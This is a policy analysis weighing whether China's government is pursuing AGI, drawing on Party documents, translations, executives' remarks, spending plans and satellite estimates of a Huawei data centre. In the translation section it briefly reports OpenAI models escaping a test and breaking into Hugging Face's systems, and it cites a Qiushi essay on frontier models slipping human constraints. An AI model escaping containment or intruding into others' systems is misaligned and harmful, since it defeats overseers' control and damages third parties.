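Some original research can also help to separate a follower by choice from a constrained frontrunner. A cheaper training method is useful to both. The evidence for a frontrunner would be stronger if a Chinese developer spent heavily on a method that nobody had shown to work, and American companies later adopted it. A follower by choice has little reason to fund something so risky.

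The same applies to plans for AI systems that improve themselves. A developer who thought the first such system would gain a permanent lead would reserve chips for automated research, even if customers had to wait. A follower would let someone else try it first. A developer can announce such plans without committing any resources, so the chips and staff it assigns to the work are much better evidence.

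### What public models reveal about a hidden one

The Chinese government has access to models at least as capable as the public ones, since any ministry or army unit can download them, but it could also have better ones in secret. For example, before April 2026, outsiders could not have discovered Mythos Preview by testing Anthropic's public models.

A very large secret project would need the same kinds of engineers and chips as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. If it had taken many of them, those companies' public models should have fallen further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a small change. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. These trends are moderate evidence against a project big enough to take many of the companies' engineers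 and chips, but almost no evidence against a small project, one with its own supply of chips, or one that uses a company's unreleased model.

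## What do Chinese leaders and official documents say about AGI?

Chinese leaders have said since 2017 that they want their country to lead the world in AI, but they have said much less about AGI. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, first used the Chinese term for AGI in the spring of 2023, and it still isn't clear what they meant by it. Analysts have to infer the government's aims from speeches, plans and Party journals, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from the same texts.

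### How analysts read Party texts

Chinese officials publish a great deal about AI, and analysts weigh it mainly by the rank of its source. Xi Jinping's own words count most, followed by statements from the Politburo and the State Council, China's cabinet, then ministry plans, then city plans. The outlet also matters, so an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, or the *People's Daily*, its main newspaper, carries more authority than one in the *Global Times*, a tabloid with an English edition for foreigners.

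An event isn't necessarily important just because top leaders attend it. The Politburo holds a half-day study session nearly every month on a topic that Xi chooses, according to *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025 therefore show that Xi cares about AI, but the other sessions show that he cares about many other topics too.

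Officials also use fixed phrases, which their subordinates repeat. "Safe and controllable" is so common in official writing on AI that another use means almost nothing, though analysts would notice if Xi dropped it.

A goal is more credible when leaders assign it to a named body. The State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, and by December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had a three-year action plan for the AI industry (translated by Triolo and Kania in *Translation*). At least that part of the national plan had become a task for which a specific ministry could be held responsible.

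Omissions are harder to interpret, because they matter only in documents that would be expected to mention AGI. Leaving AGI out of a list of national research goals would mean more than leaving it out of a plan for rural clinics.

### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean human-level AI or just "general-purpose AI", because *tongyong* means both "general" and "in general use". Writers who want to be less ambiguous can write "strong AI" instead. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, used that term in the *People's Daily* in February 2025, describing a transition "from weak AI to strong AI".

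The ambiguity matters most for the Politburo's statement of spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In one translation, China's top leaders stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence", which suggests they had adopted Silicon Valley's goal. But they may have meant "general-purpose AI", in which case they were endorsing something like ChatGPT.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the argument as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer thinks the leaders must have discussed human-level AI because everyone was talking about it at the time. The Skeptic points to a *People's Daily* article, published a couple of months after the meeting, that referred to it and explained *tongyong rengong zhineng* as systems that can do several kinds of task, unlike specialised AI. The industry ministry then made the term a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse,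 humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described called for data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth the size of American clusters at the time. The Believer may be right about what the leaders discussed, but the officials who had to act on their statement seem to have understood the term in the weaker sense.

City policies have the same problem. Kyle Chan, a China researcher who writes the newsletter High Capacity, examined the measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023 to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. He found the usual support for computing, data, models and applications, and concluded that "AI and AGI seem almost interchangeable." One goal in the measures, to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, fits the stronger sense better, because chatbots already existed in 2023.

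"General-purpose AI" can also be the wrong translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the commentator Zhong Yan discussed the incident on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong reported Elon Musk's view that once people achieve *tongyong rengong zhineng*, AI may escape human control and threaten human survival. That sentence would make no sense with "general-purpose AI." Party writers evidently know the strong meaning, so a translator has to decide case by case, and the best guide is what the writer expects the system to do.

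Translators can also add urgency. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* in AI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and elsewhere in the same article as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese has no word for "decisive". *Xianji* is closer to a head start or the initiative, which a government might want in any industry, whereas "decisive opportunity" suggests a race with a permanent winner.

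DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) first used "Next Generation" in the title of the 2017 plan and later changed it to "New Generation." "Next" implies that the technology is still to come, while "new" technology may already exist.

### From the 2017 plan to the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

The ambition to be first is clearest in the oldest of the main texts, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Its opening lines state the purpose as to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. China Justice Observer (2017) summarises the timetable, under which China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists principles that include leading in "transformational and disruptive breakthroughs" and using the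 socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects.

The plan is good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted to be a frontrunner in AI, because a government that had decided to be a fast follower would have had little reason to write any of it. But in 2017, AI mostly meant things other than AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic lists facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation as Beijing's priorities in those years.

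The plan contains the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It appears in a research item on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which Johnson quotes with the Chinese beside it. He later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, which contradicts his own quotation. The State Council was proposing a topic for mathematicians in this item, but didn't describe a system to build or set a date.

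At the Politburo session of October 2018, Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI and called the technology a way to win the initiative in global competition. He did not mention AGI, but Johnson considers the speech a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions." The speech does show an interest in original research, whereas a fast follower builds on what others have already done. But leaders ask for bold basic research in many fields, and Xi could have made the same speech without human-level AI in mind.

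Xi's next big statement came at a session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. He asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls itself. Johnson emphasises these passages but does not quote the headline of state television's report, with the instruction to "maintain an application-oriented approach". AEI treats that phrase as the central message. State television chooses such headlines to tell officials across the country what to take away from a meeting, so any reading of the session has to account for this one. Xi did say what Johnson emphasises, but the wish for home-made hardware may reflect only a fear of sanctions.

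Four months later the State Council told every province and ministry to carry out "AI Plus", a plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and international cooperation. Johnson argues that the plan ties AGI to national milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and makes "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation. However, none of the phrases Johnson quotes from the plan contains the term for AGI. The milestones in the State Council's *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the “AI+” Action* (2025) are mostly about use. More than 70 per cent of potential users should have adopted AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Officials could meet the first two targets with models no better than those of 2025.

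AI Plus is therefore poor evidence for an AGI goal, but also only weak evidence against one. A government determined to reach AGI first would still want productive factories, and it would be unlikely to ask provincial governors to build AGI. If, for illustration, such a government had an 80 per cent chance of publishing a plan like this, and a government interested only in applications had a 95 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then lower their probability of an AGI goal from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

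People who believe China is pursuing AGI can draw a different argument from the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. American Affairs lists the plan among the high-level documents that mention embodied AI, which means AI in robots, cars and other machines that act in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that China supports this technology both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. An earlier study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), helps explain why. It found "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it unwise to rely on large models alone to reach human-level AI.

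If the planners agree with these scientists, a robot on an assembly line is both an application and an AGI experiment, so the two goals partly overlap. But a government with an ageing workforce and a huge manufacturing sector would promote robots whatever it thought about AGI. If it supported robots that nobody could sell for years so that researchers could see what the robots would learn, that would be better evidence that it is pursuing AGI.

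### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, official writing about AI expressed noticeably more worry. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July by asking how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to keep AI safe. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a *Global Times* article (Chen and Gu, 2026), led with these questions but also celebrated the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

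Chinese officials share only some American fears about AI. When researchers at Anthropic warned in September that AI could lead to human extinction, Beijing dismissed the warning as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In the columnist's view, Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart. Yet The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported a day earlier that policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that worry Americans.

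On 16 November, *Qiushi* published a long essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. After listing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons as risks that cross borders, Qing turned to something "more alarming". Frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, Qing wrote, and during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival.

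Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which also collected Chinese reactions. Some Chinese readers took the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, to mean only a looser "intelligence burst". The rest of the sentence favours the stronger translation, because a burst of clever products would not threaten human survival.

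*Qiushi*'s editors stood by the essay's warning. On 27 November the journal's website ran the passage again, in a shorter article about the problems of governing AI. The essay may still be the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

The essay does not call for a slowdown. Qing wants to leave "reasonable" room for industrial experiments, keep AI under human control, and begin international cooperation with uncontroversial matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing also attacks unnamed countries for their export controls. The essay never uses the term for AGI, but it calls AI a *tongyong* (here meaning "general-purpose") disruptive technology that can improve itself.

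ChinaTalk's Believer had argued in 2025 that nobody worries about extinction without believing in transformative AI. On that reasoning, the essay is fairly strong evidence that some people close to the top of the Party take very powerful AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are trying to build it, because a leader who expects an intelligence explosion could publish the same warning whether they wanted to race to control it or wanted everyone to be careful. The timing suggests a further motive, since Xi met Donald Trump three days later with AI on the agenda.

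### Three readings of the same record

Johnson published his case in October 2025, before these warnings. He thinks AGI has gone from a distant prospect to an explicit policy goal, which the state pursues while also spreading AI through the economy. His most persuasive argument is that the two belong together. Money from applications can pay for research, and better models make better applications, so the many documents about factories don't show that leaders have no interest in the frontier. He can also point to institutions with AGI in their names and tasks, above all BIGAI, the Beijing research institute.

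His argument is weakest where it moves from general ambition to AGI in particular. When a central text lacks the term, he writes of "AGI-adjacent capabilities" or a "tacit endorsement". Almost any document about advanced AI could be described that way, even one by a government that thought AGI was a fantasy, so these descriptions are weak evidence of interest in AGI. Oddly, he leaves out the Politburo's 2023 statement, the one central text in which the top leaders named AGI as something to develop.

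Kyle Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic think the state mainly wants useful applications, as do Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China. Chan writes for Brookings that Chinese companies are "playing a different game" from the American race, even though they too are rushing to build excellent models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and may not even consider it desirable. They write that most influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

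This reading better explains what officials have had to do, which is raise adoption rates, support industry and issue licences. Some evidence from outside AI policy also supports it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the Party's 2024 resolution on reform led to a law in April 2025 that strengthened the rights of private businesses. A government preparing to take over the AI companies would be less likely to pass such a law.

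The main weakness of this evidence is its age. ChinaTalk's dialogue dates from early 2025, and the Wire China essay was written before the 2026 restrictions on travel and on exports of AI technology, which point towards more state control. Beliefs about timing can also change quickly. The columnist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). He found that the old certainty that China wasn't serious about AGI was weakening, though he thought the government's view remained unclear. ChinaTalk had described AI as one priority among many technologies. Sheehan told Thompson that AI had become "far and away the technology they care the most about", but he also said that Chinese leaders, unlike Americans, don't treat every new development as a sign that AGI is near.

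Jacob Stokes of CNAS published the most recent of the three readings in August 2026. He considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI, which he calls lenses, and concludes that the approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He also says AGI might never become China's guiding goal.

Stokes's view fits a country where a start-up founder, a mayor and a vice premier can use the same term and want different things. It also allows for change, which the other two readings explain poorly. But a mixture is compatible with almost any new document, so it is hard to prove wrong. To use it for a forecast, an analyst would have to say how much each part of the mixture matters and which official decisions would change the balance.

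Judging by the texts alone, Johnson is right that Chinese officials strongly want to lead in AI. The texts also show increasing interest in very powerful systems, but his critics are right that the practical programme is still about adoption.

### What company leaders say

Chinese company leaders are much less reserved. In remarks collected by ChinaTalk, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that AGI was the only thing worth working on for the coming decade, and the head of MiniMax compared the pursuit of AGI to the Long March, the retreat that became the Party's founding legend. Early in 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was his company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's output, so a machine that did most human work would create the world's largest industry. By September 2025 he was calling AGI a certainty and had changed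 the ultimate goal to artificial superintelligence.

Since then, discussion has shifted to AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu, at least, is an exception. Robin Li of Baidu was more doubtful, saying that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to get there.

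Johnson takes Wu's statement, together with DeepSeek's R1, as a sign that "the Party-state" now considers AGI attainable and necessary. But one executive's speech is weak evidence of what the Party-state thinks. Wu was selling cloud computing, and a forecast of unlimited demand for AI helps to sell it. Private remarks are somewhat better evidence of what a founder believes. In a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng sounds as devoted to AGI as he does in public, though he may also have been trying to win over the investors.

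A company can aim for AGI without being a frontrunner. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI more than most experts realise, but he told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of safety and security, and plan to build on the solutions.

The best evidence here of the state's position is how officials respond when they meet such a founder. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released R1, and Xi in February. Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report with him, and in the finished report the government promised AI Plus, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI in them. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that if Liang asked for an AGI programme, he doesn't seem to have got one. The meetings show that the leadership valued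 DeepSeek, and that a founder can talk constantly about AGI without officials adopting the goal or telling him to stop.

### Disinterest or concealment?

The simplest explanation for the leaders' near-silence on AGI is that they don't think about AI in those terms. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said around the start of 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer answers that this is diplomacy, and that a government in a race would say the same to avoid frightening Washington. The Believer has a point, since a government could easily say this whether or not it was racing, so Ding's statement is very weak evidence against a race.

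A general cover-up of the leadership's interest in AGI is unlikely, because censors left so much discussion of the subject in the open. Shanghai's city government announced an AGI programme in April 2025, in the same week as Xi's Politburo session. Founders kept promising AGI, and in 2026 a Party journal discussed an intelligence explosion. If the leadership had wanted to hide its interest, it could have stopped all of this with a few instructions to editors and mayors.

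Keeping only the project secret would be easier. Leaders could let everyone talk about AGI while a few officials ran a project that never appeared in a published plan, and the public discussion might help to hide it. A commission like Ding's could assign the work without a State Council notice to every province. The public texts would then look much as they do now, so they are almost no evidence against such a project.

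A sudden change in how officials write about AGI would be more revealing than the present silence. If, within a few months, cities dropped AGI from the names of their programmes, founders stopped mentioning it and BIGAI's task disappeared from its website, loss of interest would be a poor explanation. Different groups don't usually lose interest in a subject at the same time.

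## What does state spending show?

Money spent on AI can't go to pensions or warships, so spending should be better evidence of a government's priorities than official texts. But the Chinese government doesn't publish a total for AI spending, so analysts have to estimate it from science budgets, investment funds, bank loans and the accounts of state companies. These sources rarely show what the money bought.

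### Where the public money appears

China's general public budget pays for most ordinary government. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts central spending on science and technology at 388 billion yuan in 2025, or about $57 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. The government planned to raise this by 10 per cent in 2026, which MERICS's *China’s 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) treats as a sign that technology has become a higher priority. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* gives a science budget of 1.24 trillion yuan for 2025, so local governments must account for roughly two-thirds of it. None of these figures shows AI spending separately.

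China's defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). ChinaPower's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that leading unofficial estimates put real military spending 30 to 40 per cent above the official figure.

Much of the money for AI companies comes from government guidance funds, state-backed venture funds in which an official body puts up some capital and invites state companies and private investors to add more. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that such funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, and that nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. The "Big Fund" for chips has had three rounds since 2014, worth 687 billion yuan in total. In January 2025 two ministries added a 60 billion yuan fund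 specifically for AI.

State banks lend to technology companies, state telecom operators build data centres, and cities offer subsidies and tax breaks to attract firms.

### Why the totals can't simply be added

National government spending in 2025 was 28.7 trillion yuan. Central spending of 14.5 trillion and local spending of 24.4 trillion add up to 38.9 trillion because the 10.2 trillion that the central government transferred to local governments is counted in both.

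Guidance funds create the same problem. A national fund launched in 2025 puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private managers usually run. Adding up the capital at all three levels counts some of it three times. The headline figure can also be much larger than the state's contribution. GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported that this fund would bring in $138 billion, but that was the total officials hoped to attract from local governments and private firms over 20 years. The fund started with 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion.

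Other support never appears as spending. If a telecom operator builds a data centre from its own profits, the money doesn't pass through a government budget, because the state collects only part of those profits. A cheap loan from a state bank is a subsidy, but the budget doesn't record the interest the borrower saved. Even the finance ministry may not know what cities give away. It complains that some still offer unauthorised tax breaks and irregular subsidies "despite repeated prohibitions".

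### The 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan plans

The 2 trillion yuan figure that circulated in 2026 comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about that much on data centres over five years, though discussions were at an early stage. State firms such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state funds, and the total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

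The consultancy Trivium China replied the next day in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), which traces the figure to January 2025, when officials launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reported at the time that officials expected the work to attract about 400 billion yuan a year, or 2 trillion over five years.

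The amounts match, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was involved both times, but the descriptions differ. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) also cover identifying data and controlling access to it, and the January figure was for investment the work would attract, not state funding. If Trivium is right, the June report is no evidence that Beijing had become more ambitious. If Bloomberg's sources described the funding correctly, the state was preparing to pay a larger share than it had suggested in January 2025.

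In July, an NDRC spokesperson gave a larger figure, expecting computing networks to receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). At about 6.79 yuan to the dollar, that is $589 billion over five years, or $118 billion a year.

The spokesperson said this investment relied mainly on enterprises, so most of it is not government spending. But "enterprises" can include state-owned ones such as China Mobile, so the money isn't necessarily private. Bloomberg's 2 trillion could be the state-led part of the 4 trillion, but Xinhua gives no breakdown that would settle this.

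In September the industry ministry published a third figure, 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by 2030, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). It probably overlaps with the other two, so adding all three to get 9.8 trillion yuan would count some of the money twice.

The ministry also set a target of 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity for AI. China had 2,185 in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). At that rate, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. The planners either expect growth to slow sharply or chose a target they were sure to meet, and neither suggests that the government is in a hurry.

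### Comparison with American companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending for 2026 to total $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The middle of that range is about six times the Chinese yearly average of $118 billion, and more than the whole Chinese five-year total.

The two figures don't cover quite the same things. Amazon's spending includes its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for only about 65 per cent of it in the third quarter. If that share held all year, leaving out Amazon's other spending would reduce the ratio from 6.2 to about 5.5. On the other hand, the American figure covers just four companies, while the Chinese one covers the whole country.

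Chinese data centres also generally cost less to build, Bloomberg notes, because labour, components and construction are cheaper. But buildings are the smaller part of the cost. Google spent about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If Chinese companies divided their spending the same way, and paid American prices for equipment but half the American price for buildings, their $118 billion would buy what about $159 billion buys in the United States (118 × (0.65 + 2 × 0.35)). That is still less than a quarter of what the four companies are spending.

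The choice of exchange rate matters less. At the rate *China Daily* used in January 2025, 4 trillion yuan is $546 billion instead of $589 billion.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the Chinese money will be spent. The American companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The Chinese total is a forecast, part of a programme of six infrastructure networks, including water and logistics, that is projected to cost 25 trillion yuan. In late August the NDRC was still working out how to finance the programme, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). Guidance funds are a discouraging precedent. Those outside public-private infrastructure had commitments for 62 per cent of their target, or 6.44 trillion yuan out of 10.39 trillion, and investors don't always pay in what they commit.

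The comparison is also between a country and a group of companies, so it doesn't show which government cares more about AI. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* concluded in 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI was probably larger than American government funding, but that American private investment was far larger than Chinese. If the Chinese government were determined to reach AGI first, it would have to make up much of that difference with public money, assuming it could buy enough chips. None of the published plans includes nearly that much spending, which is moderate evidence against an open sprint.

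### How CSET estimated research spending

Data centres are only part of the cost of AI, and most careful studies of Chinese budgets have covered research. In 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China's total spending on AI systems had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often repeated the second figure as if it were government research spending. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper (Acharya and Arnold 2019), used published data to estimate what the government could plausibly have spent on AI research in 2018.

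The researchers started with the finance ministry's figure for all science and technology spending, 832.7 billion yuan, and picked out the parts labelled as research. For each part, they looked for a programme that published details of its projects, estimated what share of its money went to AI, and applied that share to the whole part.

For basic research, they used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A search for terms such as "machine learning" found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the money, while the foundation's own categories gave 1.2 per cent for AI alone. For applied research, they read 40 calls for proposals, covering 594 projects. AI projects accounted for 3 per cent of the funds under a strict definition and 13 per cent under a generous one. They lowered the higher figure to 10 per cent because much of that money was for robots and "smart" infrastructure.

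The military estimate was mostly guesswork. The ministry's detailed items did not account for 308.8 billion yuan of science spending. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it might be military, although they thought this highly unlikely. They then assumed that 60 per cent was for research and that AI's share was between 1 and 10 per cent.

| Type of research, 2018 | Total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) |
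|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military, at most | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The estimated total was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. The researchers had little confidence in the exact figures but considered it highly unlikely that the government was spending tens of billions a year on AI research. The estimate excluded guidance funds, because companies spend only part of that investment on research. Under generous assumptions, these funds might have put another $2–8 billion into AI businesses.

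Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, repeated part of the exercise with the American government's narrower definition of AI. They found that AI received 0.7 per cent of the money in the applied programmes, not 3 to 13 per cent. Using their share in the table would reduce the figure for applied AI research from at least 11 billion yuan to 2.6 billion, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as AI. They also objected to extending the results to the whole budget, because the two programmes with complete data accounted for only about a tenth of civilian government research and both studies had chosen programmes known to fund AI. They concluded that nobody could make a credible national estimate.

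That objection is sound if the aim is a precise figure. It weakens Acharya and Arnold's main conclusion less, because the total could have reached tens of billions only if AI took a far larger share of the unseen research than of the visible programmes.

The 2018 figures are badly out of date. The 2025 science budget was about 1.5 times as large, and scaling up CSET's range in proportion gives roughly $3–13 billion. But this assumes that AI still gets the same share of research money as it did before ChatGPT, and that share has surely grown.

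The most useful estimate since then is a Bank of America projection from June 2025, which VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* reports. The bank expected AI programmes in China to cost $84–98 billion, including $56 billion of public investment. The public figure covers more than research spending, so it doesn't show a sevenfold increase since 2018. It is also close to the 400 billion yuan a year ($54.6 billion) that officials had announced for data infrastructure that January. If the bank relied on that announcement, its estimate is not independent evidence.

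### How large a programme could the budget hide?

According to the finance ministry's summary, the central government's own spending in 2025 was 4,303 billion yuan, but the listed items add up to only 3,586 billion. Most of the unlisted 717 billion yuan (about $106 billion) must be ordinary expenditure, because the summary covers only seven of the budget's more than 20 categories, omitting public administration, for example. But outsiders can't tell from the summary whether some of it funds a secret programme. The defence budget is another obvious place to hide one.

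| Yearly cost of a secret programme | In yuan | Share of unlisted central spending | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.7 billion | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $10 billion | 68 billion | 9% | 4% |
| $100 billion | 679 billion | 95% | 36% |

A programme in the first row could pay for a lot of military software, and no outsider would find it in the budget. The second row is roughly what it would cost to build, over four years, something like Meta's two part-owned data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. China could probably hide that in its budget too. Finding no trace of such a programme in the accounts is therefore almost no evidence against it.

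A programme that cost $100 billion a year would be much harder to hide, though that is still less than any of the four American companies is spending. It would need nearly all of the unlisted money or more than a third of the defence budget. The government would also struggle to afford it. Central revenue fell by 6.5 per cent in 2025, and interest on debt took 19 per cent of the central government's own spending.

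Officials could spread the cost of a secret AI project over several sources. In 2025 the government put 800 billion yuan from special bonds into more than 1,400 projects for "major national strategies" and security. That is an average of less than $85 million per project, but one or two could be very large. State banks and telecom operators could pay for more outside the budget. Contract notices can reveal some military purchases that the budget doesn't show.

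### Why money doesn't reveal intent

Even complete accounts would leave the government's aim in doubt, because they wouldn't show what the data centres were used for. Xinhua presents the six networks as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, and an analyst quoted in Semafor's *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) thought the economy as a whole would benefit most. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* that the national computing network is meant to pool scarce capacity and send work to wherever there is room. This would spread chips among many users, whereas a sprint would concentrate them.

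The terms of state investment also fit industrial policy better than an AGI project. State money is supposed to be invested for 15 or 20 years, but it passes through local officials who change posts every three to five years and fund managers who want early returns. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as going public by a set date. Founders under these terms have good reason to avoid research that may take ten years to pay off. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) likewise argues that state funding favours industrial automation over the most advanced AI research.

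But low spending on data centres doesn't show a lack of ambition, since a constrained frontrunner might pay for chip factories first. The three rounds of the Big Fund fit that explanation, though they could also reflect just a fear of sanctions.

American spending is just as hard to interpret. Fitzgerald counts how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's chief executive talked instead about a cloud business with a trillion dollars in revenue. Spending of $118 billion a year by hundreds of Chinese companies and agencies can't prove that China is racing to AGI if $220 billion a year doesn't prove that Amazon is.

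## Could a large AI project be hidden from satellites and chip records?

A data centre is harder to hide than a budget item because it takes up land, draws electricity and gives off heat, and somebody has to make, buy or smuggle its chips. Outsiders can photograph the buildings, estimate how much computing goes on in them, and compare the number of chips China has with the number a secret project would need.

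### How Epoch AI measured a Huawei site

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They knew where to look because the campus was never a secret. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and Huawei's own documents describe servers there that are mainly for training and running large models.

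Cottier and Bye first had to separate the AI buildings from the ordinary ones. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a building with little cooling is unlikely to contain many AI chips. They excluded the North zone, which left four finished buildings.

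They then counted the cooling units on these four buildings, noted their type and size, and estimated how much heat the units could remove. A building can't run more equipment than it can cool, so this gives a rough limit on its IT power, the electricity that goes to chips, servers and networking. The combined limit for the four buildings was 286 megawatts (MW).

An empty building can have cooling towers too, but satellite images also showed signs that the site was running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which suggests they were spinning. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a public directory of data centres, gives the date each building was first seen operating.

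| Building | Main evidence | Operating by | Site total, H100-equivalents | Site total, IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Moving fans | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| 2 (West) | Local government's completion notice | December 2026 (forecast) | 104,000 | 216 MW |

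The power figures are lower than the cooling would allow because Epoch AI assumed the server racks were about 76 per cent full. For all four buildings, 286 MW × 0.76 is about 217 MW, which matches the last row.

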